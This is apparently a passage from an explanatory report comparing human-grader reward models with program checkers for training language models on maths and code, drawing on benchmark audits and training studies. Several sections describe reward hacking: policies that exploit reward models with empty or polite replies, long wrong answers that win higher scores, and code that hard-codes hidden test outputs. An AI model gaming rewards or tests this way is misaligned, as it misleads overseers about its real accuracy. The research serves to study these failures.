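| STEM only | 4,918 | 79.9% | 68.5% | 70.9% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 71.4% | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 66.8% | 86.2% |

The English model's results support the popular claim about maths but not about code, its weakest field. One possible reason is that human graders can run a program, while a reward model scores it from the text alone.

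Specialist verdicts on STEM questions gave almost the same maths results as general verdicts, at 79.9% and 79.8%. But the STEM set was only about a quarter of the size of the general set, so each of its pairs may have been more useful.

The multilingual pairs had the lowest inter-grader agreement of the four groups, yet the reward model trained on them had the best overall RM-Bench score, 82.4% against 79.9% for the English model. The differences in agreement were small after filtering, so they probably didn't cause the difference in scores. Still, a developer who chose the group with the highest agreement would have missed the best-scoring model.

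A reward model trained only on code did poorly even on code. Wang and colleagues think this is because RM-Bench's code pairs differ only in whether the program works, and the solutions often have few comments, like answers in programming competitions. The HelpSteer3 graders had also judged comments and coding style. If so, the reward model learned the graders' preferences, but the test measured only whether the program worked.

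The model's scores at different levels of difficulty support this explanation. RM-Bench counts a pair as easy if the correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and as hard if the wrong answer is. The code-only model scored 94.0% on easy pairs, the highest of all the models, but 52.2% on hard ones, barely better than chance. Although the code graders agreed closely after filtering, the reward model trained on their verdicts could hardly tell working code from broken code when the broken code was longer or more elaborately formatted.

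### Long wrong answers

The English model had a milder form of the same problem. Given a short correct answer and a short wrong one, it preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the figure fell to 59.8%, and adding formatting such as headings and lists reduced it to 54.9%. The multilingual model was much less sensitive to length, with figures of 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7% for the same comparisons.

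Suppose a reward model has learned to add 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for each extra paragraph. A wrong answer with five extra paragraphs then scores half a point more than a short correct one. If writing more is easier for the policy than solving the problem, as is likely on difficult maths, the policy can raise its score without becoming more accurate.

A preference for longer answers is hard to remove from the data because it is often reasonable. A longer solution may show more of the working, and a grader who can't follow a two-line proof may be right to choose one that explains its steps. The reward model is trained on graders' choices but not their reasons, unless the developer also trains it on their written comments.

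### Writing a critique first

An ordinary reward model takes the question and answer and outputs a score directly, with no chance to work out the integral first. A newer kind, the generative reward model, writes a critique in ordinary language before giving a score or picking a winner. Given the answers 9 and 27, it can find the antiderivative, identify the solution that didn't divide by three, and choose the other.

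Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning too. The model writes several critiques of the same pair and receives a reward for each one whose verdict matches the graders' label. Wang and colleagues first tried this with Llama 3.3 70B and failed, but it worked once they switched to a model that already reasoned at length before answering.

| Trained on HelpSteer3's general, STEM and code pairs | Maths | Code | Chat |
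|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 84.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% |
| Critique, then score | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.6% |
| Average of 32 critiques | 93.5% | 77.8% | 73.6% |

Writing a critique helped reward models in maths and code, where reasoning can uncover a mistake, but not in chat. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two kinds of reward model started from different language models.

The graders' verdicts on maths may not account for much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also trained a critique-writing model on HelpSteer2, which had no separate group of STEM specialists, and it scored 91.2% on maths, compared with 74.1% for the ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The language model seems to have been able to check much of the maths already, and the main benefit probably came from letting it do so. This weakens the link between agreement and a good reward, because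 a model that solves the problem itself relies less on the graders' verdicts.

An ordinary reward model uses about as much computation per score as generating one word, while a critique may run to hundreds of words. Wang and colleagues estimate that judging with a critique takes more than 100 times as much computation, or more than 3,200 times with 32 critiques. They consider this impractical for many uses, including RLHF, where training a policy can require millions of scores.

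A critique can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to list criteria, compare two answers on each one, and then name a winner. When they rewarded only the final verdict, accuracy at picking the winner on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A policy can similarly learn to reach a correct final answer through an invalid step.

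Their remedy resembles process supervision. They trained a second model to judge one criterion at a time, without seeing the overall verdict, and rewarded the first model for agreeing with it. They also used good examples to guide the first model's choice of criteria. Accuracy rose to 65.8% on individual criteria and 76.7% on the final verdict. These figures depend partly on how faithfully a language model converted the human graders' feedback into the reference judgements.

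### Which fields do reward models judge best?

Chen and colleagues also collected RM-Bench scores by field for 18 judges, including their own models, ordinary reward models and general language models. Code was the weakest field for 16 of them, safety was the strongest for 16, and maths came in between for most. Many of these judges are small or old, so the scores matter less than the pattern. Safety verdicts depend heavily on what a developer wants the model to refuse, but a refusal is easy to recognise in the text, whereas a bug often isn't.

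Training a model on one field can raise or lower its accuracy in another. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a critique-writing model on maths, then code, then safety, and tested it on RewardBench after each stage. Maths training raised its maths accuracy from 86.6% to 96.4% and its code accuracy from 86.8% to 91.6%, but reduced its safety accuracy from 71.9% to 68.9%. Safety training, the last stage, raised safety accuracy to 82.2% but lowered maths accuracy somewhat.

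The maths figures may be too high. Wang and colleagues point out that RewardBench's correct maths solutions tend to put the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it after a heading. A reward model could score well by recognising the layout.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models cope with diverse preferences, found the opposite of the usual claim about STEM. The best ordinary reward models chose the right answer 73.1% of the time on chat and 73.2% on safety, but less often on writing and reasoning. With a larger set of answers to choose from, they scored 56.1% on chat and 42.0% on reasoning. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can recognise an intended style, so these results may mean only that style is harder to judge in a reasoned argument. They suggest, though, that a reward model's strength in maths depends on whether it is asked to judge correctness.

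*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of the weaknesses of the original RewardBench. Reward models must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score about 25%. The maths questions range from school geometry and physics to university chemistry and calculus, and the researchers checked each one by hand. The benchmark has no code section.

| | Factual accuracy | Maths | Safety | Precise instructions |
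|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (score only) | 84.6% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general language model) | 75.5% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (general language model) | 82.7% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 41.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason before judging, was well ahead of the best score-only model in maths but behind it on safety and factual accuracy. All three are now old, and newer general models would probably do better. Writing criteria first doesn't guarantee a good result. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a small reward model that writes criteria first scored 61.9% on the same maths questions, far below the score-only model of similar size in the table.

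The hardest of these four categories was the one people would disagree about least. Each question adds a precise rule to an ordinary request, such as "Answer without the letter u", and only one of the four answers follows it. Malik and colleagues used short programs to decide which answers followed the rules. The best score-only model still got a third of these questions wrong, and many other leading reward models got more than half wrong.

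## If a program can check the answer, what are human graders for?

Malik and colleagues needed no graders or reward model to find the answers that avoided the letter u, because a short program could check each one. Much of maths and programming can be checked the same way. Competent experts would all say that the area under y = x² from 0 to 3 is 9, so a developer can store the 9 once and have a program compare every later answer with it. The program costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time, and gives no extra credit for length or neat headings.

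Convergent answers in STEM seem to make human graders' verdicts unnecessary, which is an awkward objection to the popular claim that such answers make the verdicts more useful.

### Checking a maths answer

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes. For a maths problem with a known answer, the program extracts the model's final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the answer key.

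Extracting the final answer can be difficult because a solution may contain dozens of numbers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on training its first widely used reasoning model, has the model write its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box. For one set of school problems, *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, takes the last number in the response. That usually works, but if a model correctly gives an area as 9 and then adds that it confirmed this in 2 ways, the program would take 2 as the answer and give no reward.

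The program then has to recognise that 9, 9.0 and 27/3 are the same number. Simple cases need only arithmetic, but algebraic answers need software that can tell whether two expressions are equal. A poor method can mark a correct answer wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth on top. The answer key gave √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball, and the model answered P/(3√6). These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows. But the benchmark's scoring program gave the answer zero because it measured how much editing would turn one expression into the other.

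### Checking code

For code, the program runs the model's answer on inputs that the model has not seen and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Tests for the averaging function from earlier might be:

| Input | Expected output | Commented function | Uncommented function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| empty list | 0 | crashes | 0 |

If the answer has to pass every test, the commented function gets 0 and the uncommented one gets 1.

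The tests have to stay hidden, because a model that saw these three could write a function that returns 5, 7 and 0 for their inputs and nothing sensible for any others.

### From a 0 or a 1 to a new policy

*Tulu 3* keeps the usual RLHF objective, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. A correct answer earns 10 and any other answer earns 0. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 10-point difference in reward would mean that more than 99.99% of graders preferred the correct answer, so the policy trains as if graders almost never disagreed.

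DeepSeek's algorithm compares the policy's answers with each other. The policy answers each question 16 times. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for the group and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, the results are:

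| Correct answers out of 16 | Result for each correct answer | Result for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

If only one of 16 answers is correct, training strongly reinforces it. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question.

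DeepSeek also gave a reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between set markers. Once every answer in a group does this, the extra reward cancels out.

### How the method spread

*Tulu 3* gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in late 2024. The paper credited earlier projects that had trained models on correct maths answers or on feedback from running code. Its contribution was to make the method one stage in training a general assistant, using about 30,000 prompts that tested maths and the ability to follow precise instructions.

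They also found that, on the school maths problems, the checker alone worked better than the checker plus a reward model's scores, which seemed to add noise. This is direct evidence for the objection, although it comes from one set of fairly easy problems.

Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* described a model called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a plain next-word predictor using only rewards that a program could compute. Its score on a school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored final answers or steps, because it had found that policies learned to exploit them in long training runs and that retraining the reward models took a lot of computation.

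R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes about 5.3 million answers, all marked without human graders. For comparison, PRM800K's graders labelled 75,000 solutions.

By 2026 the method was standard in published research. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists maths and programming as the method's main uses, along with newer ones such as reading text in images and counting objects. It is harder to say how much the leading companies rely on it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, but developers of the most complex models have not published the full details.

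### The work left for people

A program can check an answer only if someone has written the question and worked out the correct answer. The policy learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right, so developers need new problems near the limit of its ability, and that limit keeps moving. This may explain why Outlier paid the mathematician circe described nothing if the model solved his problem too quickly.

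Somebody also has to decide what the tests for code should be, although models can do much of the writing. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites, which don't publish their tests, and had an earlier model write programs that generated test inputs. It then selected tests using submissions that the sites had already judged. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed, and from the rest chose those that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

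People are still useful for judging quality, which a reward for correct answers doesn't measure. R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To build R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite many more, and people checked the results. Code has a similar problem. METR found that project maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests.

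Language models have also replaced human graders on some questions that a program can't check. To train R1, DeepSeek built a reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 preference pairs on such questions. It had a language model judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, which guards against length bias, a common problem among human graders.

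### Rubrics as rewards

Many scientific questions have no final answer to extract. If a student asks why ice floats, experts will agree on the physics, but no program can match an explanation against a key. A developer can instead have an expert write a rubric and a language model check each criterion. The reward is the share of the points that the answer earns. An invented example:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
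|---|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Explains that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules further apart in ice | 3 | No | 0 |
| Explains that a floating object displaces its own weight of water | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Does not claim that ice floats because of trapped air | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | 7 |

The answer earns 0.7 and would earn 1 if it also explained the hydrogen bonds. As in ProfBench, the expert who writes the rubric makes the difficult decisions, such as giving three points for the hydrogen bonds and none for clear writing.

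Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this on medicine and science, comparing rubric rewards with a common alternative in which a language model gives each answer a single overall rating. The best rubric method improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test, and by 7% on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. These are relative improvements, so 7% would raise a score from 50% to 53.5%. Rubrics also made smaller judging models more reliable.

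The science result is smaller than the health result but more convincing. GPQA Diamond has fixed correct options, so a model can't raise its score by writing answers that suit a checklist. HealthBench marks answers against rubrics, so some of the gain there may come from learning to cover the sort of points rubrics contain. Gunjal and colleagues also work at Scale AI, which sells expert-written data and would benefit from demand for rubrics.

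Rubrics can be useful even when an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes rubrics that deduct marks for invalid steps in maths solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss. Such a rubric could have penalised o3 for ruling out only straight-line functions before giving its correct answer, 5x. The survey also reports that training on both checkable problems and open-ended questions with rubrics worked better than training on either alone.

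### When the tests are wrong

A checker is consistent, but it also repeats any mistake its makers put into it. Recent audits of well-known benchmarks have found many such mistakes. These benchmarks test models rather than train them, but a training set built the same way would presumably have similar faults, and developers may check it less carefully.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues that METR used, should have been one of the cleanest benchmarks. To build it, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 issues, and kept 500.

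In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 issues that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. These were the issues most likely to be faulty, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty even if the other 362 issues were all sound.

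The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited issues, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one issue, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original developer had written a helper function named get_annotation, and the tests imported it by name. The issue never mentioned that name, so a working fix with a differently named helper would fail.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the issue didn't ask for. One issue described a missing solution in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The original developer had fixed that problem and two others at once, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed only the problem described in the issue, so they failed the tests.

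OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited SWE-bench Pro too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and the flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

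The engineers also often found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. They chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. The difference suggests that deciding whether a test is good enough takes judgement that experts can disagree on.

### When the answer key is wrong

Maths problems can contain errors too, even after expert review. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, which received funding for it from OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, other experts reviewed each problem, and a script checks the answers. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

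That estimate was far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version released that June addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that models scored higher on the corrected problems, though their ranking stayed similar. So some answers that the old version marked wrong were probably right. Epoch AI's announcements don't break the errors down by type.

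The earlier reviewers may have missed so much because checking a solution is different from solving the problem independently. A reviewer who follows the author's argument can easily accept its hidden assumption and so agree with a wrong answer.

Ansari and colleagues had physicists review questions in their own specialisms from six physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from published exercises and exams, only four of the 152 apparent model failures they reviewed were the model's mistakes. The rest came from wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, missing assumptions, or programs that didn't recognise a correct answer. On a condensed matter physics benchmark that experts had written from scratch, 29 of the 50 questions needed repair and one had to be removed.

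The condensed matter figures cover the whole benchmark, but the 152 cases do not. On the three benchmarks drawn from exercises and exams, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so the results don't show how common faults are among all the questions. The audit would also have missed any question there on which the model's wrong answer matched a wrong key.

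A faulty answer key can waste a question or reinforce a mistake. Suppose the key for the area question says 27. If the policy always answers 9, all 16 answers get zero and the question is wasted. If four of the 16 answers omit the division by three, those four get +1.73 each and the twelve correct answers get −0.58 each, so training strengthens the mistake. Tests that check too little have a similar effect because they reward incomplete work. The checker gives the same verdict on every run, so the developer sees no disagreement that might reveal the problem.

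### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can avoid answer keys by using a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use one called Lean to test models on 68 unsolved conjectures. No expert has to read the proofs. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, or its negation, without adding assumptions.

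They chose this partly because custom checking programs had proved unreliable. An earlier Epoch AI benchmark of open problems used a separate program to check each solution, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

Someone still has to translate the conjecture into Lean. A careless translation might require a number to be both positive and negative. Any claim about such a number is true because none exists, so Lean would accept a proof that has no bearing on the original problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a widely used set of competition problems. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, reviewed each one, and Epoch AI has asked for further expert review because its own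 staff are not Lean specialists.

### Who does the work

All this takes a lot of skilled labour. Software engineers carried out more than 7,300 individual reviews for OpenAI's original review of SWE-bench and its two audits, not counting second checks. AI developers often hire such people through companies such as Scale AI and Mercor, sometimes at rates like Meta's $250 an hour. These companies have a commercial interest in the idea that AI needs expert judgement, but the audits give it some independent support.

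### Agreement in the answer key

Human graders aren't needed to judge whether an answer is correct when the question has a reliable answer key. Paying them to compare answers would waste money, and a reward model trained on their comparisons would probably judge correctness less accurately than the key.

Expert agreement still matters, but it is needed earlier, when the answer key is written. A question can have a key only if competent experts would reach the same answer, and a program can then check responses against that answer. An expert's mistake in a key also does more harm than a misjudged preference pair, which affects only that pair. R1-Zero went through its questions about 1.6 times and answered each one 16 times per pass, so each key was used to grade about 26 responses.

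It makes sense to look for disagreement before training starts. If three mathematicians solve a new problem separately and one gets a different answer, either someone has made a mistake or the question is ambiguous, and the author can fix it.

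## How much more accurate has human feedback made models?

A language model can please graders more without getting more answers right. Graders strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but that doesn't show how many more problems InstructGPT could solve. To measure accuracy, researchers have to test a model on questions with known answers before and after training, and few have published such tests. Lightman and colleagues' best-of-N results aren't such a test, because the model that wrote the solutions didn't change.

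### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a rare comparison of a leading commercial model before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability in exams came mainly from learning to predict text, and that RLHF had no significant effect on it. Consistent with this, the base model wrote code that passed the tests for 67% of the short Python tasks in HumanEval. It also solved 92% of the primary-school word problems in GSM8K, although its training data had included some of GSM8K's practice questions.

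The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions, which a model answers with a letter, while RLHF mostly changes how a model writes out an answer. Averaging over many subjects could also hide gains on some exams if losses on others cancelled them out. The report's summary says that training after the next-word stage improved GPT-4 on measures of factuality, so RLHF may have made the model less likely to state falsehoods without making it better at exams.

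OpenAI also withheld the training method and the make-up of the data. If only a few of the verdicts concerned calculus, the result shows little about what many expert verdicts on the subject would do. It does show that a developer could put a model through RLHF and end up with a much more popular product with the same exam results.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school problems, and Lightman and colleagues later followed up the comparison. The DeepMind researchers trained a large language model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. The first was the share of problems with a wrong final answer. For the second, graders looked for a wrong step in solutions whose final answer was right.

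They began with two versions of the model. One simply saw five worked examples in its prompt. The other had learned to imitate the solutions that people had written for GSM8K. Each version then went through a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produced 96 attempts at a problem, some rule selected good ones, and the model learned to imitate those. The rule could be:

- the answer key, which accepted any solution with the right final answer
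- a reward model that had learned from the answer key
- a reward model that had learned from graders' verdicts on individual steps, which chose the best next step each time.

| Starting model | Feedback in reinforcement learning | Wrong final answers | Right answers with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | None | 54.3% | Not measured |
| Examples in the prompt | Answer key | 36.4% | 12.4% |
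| Examples in the prompt | Reward model trained on the answer key | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| Imitated human solutions | None | 41.1% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Answer key | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Imitated human solutions | Reward model trained on the answer key | 31.2% | 3.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Reward model trained on graders' verdicts | 34.4% | 3.8% |

The figures for wrong final answers come from one attempt at each problem, so they measure the policy alone. The figures for reasoning errors count only mistakes in the one solution that a reward model picked from 96, which makes the policies look better than they were.

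Human graders' verdicts on the steps in solutions reduced wrong answers from 41.1% to 34.4%, a fairly large gain. But using the answer key alone did nearly as well, and a reward model trained on the answer key did better than both. Part of the graders' gain may also have come from the answer key. They had marked only 1,560 usable solutions, so the researchers started the graders' reward model from a copy of the one trained on the answer key.

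The two kinds of error changed differently because training on an answer key rewards any solution that reaches the right number, even if the reasoning is wrong. One problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A policy trained on the answer key correctly calculated that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

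It is harder to explain why the reward model trained on the same key led to much better reasoning, with an error rate of 5.5% instead of 12.4%. Uesato and colleagues found that its judgements of individual steps matched the graders' 85% of the time, but matched the answer-key labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. They suspect that the model learned to check steps, even though it was trained only to judge final answers, because recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally.

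They warn that this may hold only for maths, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. It may not hold for harder maths either, because correct answers there more often follow wrong steps.

The smallest differences in the table mean very little, because the graders often disagreed about reasoning errors. For the policy with a 3.4% reasoning error rate, at least one grader found a mistake in 6.8% of solutions, but the two graders never both found a mistake in the same solution.

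### Policies trained on HelpSteer3

Human feedback seems to improve models more when they are judged by preference. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They then tested it on WildBench, a set of 1,024 varied requests from real users.

| Reward model used in training | Its score on RM-Bench | WildBench coding | WildBench data analysis and maths | WildBench overall |
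|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.7 | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| English (general, STEM and code) | 79.9% | 62.0 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 54.7 | 50.8 | 55.5 |
| An older NVIDIA reward model | 70.7% | 57.6 | 53.4 | 58.9 |

With the English reward model, the coding score rose by 10.3 points and the data analysis score by 4.3. Another language model assigned these scores after reading the answers, so they aren't accuracy rates, and a coding score of 62 doesn't mean that 62% of the programs worked.

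Creative requests gained 9.5 points, almost as much as coding and more than twice as much as data analysis and maths. These results don't fit the popular claim about STEM. Wang and colleagues think HelpSteer3 may contain too few tasks like those in the data analysis category, which could explain that category's small gain.

A more accurate reward model didn't produce a better-rated policy either. The multilingual reward model scored highest on RM-Bench but led to the smallest improvement on WildBench. The older reward model scored much lower on RM-Bench but led to more than twice as much improvement on WildBench.

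The three runs also used different prompts, drawn from each reward model's own training data, and the policy chosen from the English run had trained for 430 steps, compared with 90 for the multilingual one. Answer length may also have affected the results. The English reward model was much more biased towards long answers than the multilingual one, and the language model that awarded the WildBench scores may have had the same bias.

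In one published example, the models were asked to write a folk tune in a simple text notation. The original model gave a tune and a short explanation, as did the model trained with the multilingual reward model. The model trained with the English reward model gave a guide to the notation, a tune called "Misty Morn", a line-by-line commentary, a list of software and five tips for composers. The commentary called the last note a whole note, but the tune's settings make it a half note. One example can't show how common such mistakes were, but many judges would probably prefer the longer answer.

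Training against a reward model can also fail outright. In an earlier attempt with the English reward model, the policy collapsed after about 140 steps, and the researchers had to restart with smaller adjustments at each step.

### Gains from checkers

Verifiable rewards have produced larger gains, and those gains are in accuracy. R1-Zero, for example, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a school maths competition. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used preference-based training only in the last stages of the final version of R1, to improve the model's language.

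More recently, in *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 24,000 programming problems, using unit tests as the reward. On average across four coding benchmarks, the share of programs that worked rose from 25.0% to 37.0% for the smaller model and from 31.8% to 39.1% for the larger one.

Neither result can be compared directly with Uesato's or NVIDIA's. R1-Zero was far larger than the other models and was given different problems, and a model that starts at 15.6% has more room to improve than one that starts at 74%. For a fair comparison, researchers have to train the same model on the same problems twice, once with a learned reward and once with a checker.

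### The same model with two rewards

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran what is probably the cleanest published test of human verdicts against a checker. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of step labels from OpenAI's human graders. They then trained three small Qwen models on about 8,000 competition maths problems, basing the reward on either the reward model's step scores or a program that compared final answers with a key.

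For code, Zhu and colleagues compared unit tests with several reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on a mix of human and AI preferences, and their own CodeScaler. CodeScaler learned from pairs of programs in which one had passed all its tests and the other had failed, and no person judged the pairs.

| Model | Subject | Source of the learned reward | Before training | Learned reward | Checker |
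|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | Graders' step labels | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths | Graders' step labels | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Maths | Graders' step labels | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Code | Human and AI preferences | 25.0% | 29.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Code | Test results | 25.0% | 38.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Code | Human and AI preferences | 31.8% | 35.1% | 39.1% |
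| Qwen3-14B | Code | Test results | 31.8% | 43.4% | 39.1% |

All the figures are accuracy, averaged over five maths benchmarks or four coding ones.

In maths, training on the graders' labels raised accuracy by about 7 to 10 points, roughly as much as training with the checker did. This is the strongest evidence that human judgments can make a policy more accurate. The policies trained on the labels also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of those trained with the checker, presumably because a score for every step of a solution carries more information than one score at the end.

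Standard reinforcement learning gives each step of a solution credit for the total of the scores that follow it. Opening steps that only discuss how to approach a problem tend to score well because they contain nothing wrong, so the policy learned to write those and never solve anything. Training collapsed after 25 training steps, and accuracy soon fell well below where it had started. Cheng and colleagues instead gave each step credit for the lowest score still to come, so one bad step lowered the credit of every step before it, and steps after the worst one received none.

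This delayed the problem but did not remove it. Whenever the researchers relied on the reward model alone, the policy eventually learned to exploit it. In one run this happened at step 270, when the reward model's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Some policies learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to give an empty reply. The reward model scored each step without information about whether more would follow, so it did not penalise a polite opening even when no solution came after it.

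The accuracies in the table come from the best saved copy of each policy, so the later collapse doesn't affect them. A developer without an answer key would have found it harder to know when to stop training.

Cheng and colleagues prevented the cheating by giving the checker the answers to a tenth of the problems and using the reward model's scores throughout. This combination gave each of the three models its highest average, including 53.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But nearly all the advantage for that model came from one competition test, on which the combined method scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the model averaged 45.4% with the graders' labels, 45.3% with the checker and 46.0% with both.

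Combining rewards can also reduce accuracy. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used step scores from a process reward model on questions where every attempt had failed, and a checker on the rest. Three of the process reward models it tested left the policy less accurate than training with the checker alone, and a fourth left it less accurate than before training. Only the paper's own method did substantially better than the checker alone.

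In code, training with the reward model based partly on human preferences produced less than half the gain of training with the checker, 4.4 points against 12.1 for the smaller model and 3.3 against 7.3 for the larger one. When Zhu and colleagues added more problems, training with the reward model collapsed before the end. Like NVIDIA's code-only model, the reward model had probably learned a lot about style that doesn't affect whether a program runs.

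The reward model that outperformed direct test results was itself trained on test results. Zhu and colleagues attribute its advantage to its finer scores. When every attempt fails the tests, a reward model can still give the closest one a higher score. It can also score programs for which nobody has written tests. With about 20,000 extra problems that had no tests, the smaller Qwen model reached 39.6%.

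The same pattern appears in maths. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a step-by-step reward model on machine-generated labels. The policy trained with that reward model scored 41.1%, compared with 38.0% when trained with an answer checker and 29.7% before training. So the benefit of a learned reward seems to come from scoring partial progress, and people don't have to supply the labels.

Not all results for code agree. *ACECODER* (2025) also trained policies on both kinds of reward, and found the clearest gains when the reward came from running the tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, advises developers to use execution-based rewards whenever tests exist and to treat other rewards as supplements.

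The choice of checker also matters. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based maths checkers often reject correct answers, and more often as the policy improves. Language-model checkers make fewer such mistakes on a fixed set of answers, but policies learn to exploit them, so the reward rises while real performance doesn't. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that the two kinds gave similar results when most answers were plain numbers, but that a strong language model was a much better checker when answers were harder to compare.

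### How much of the gain belongs to graders

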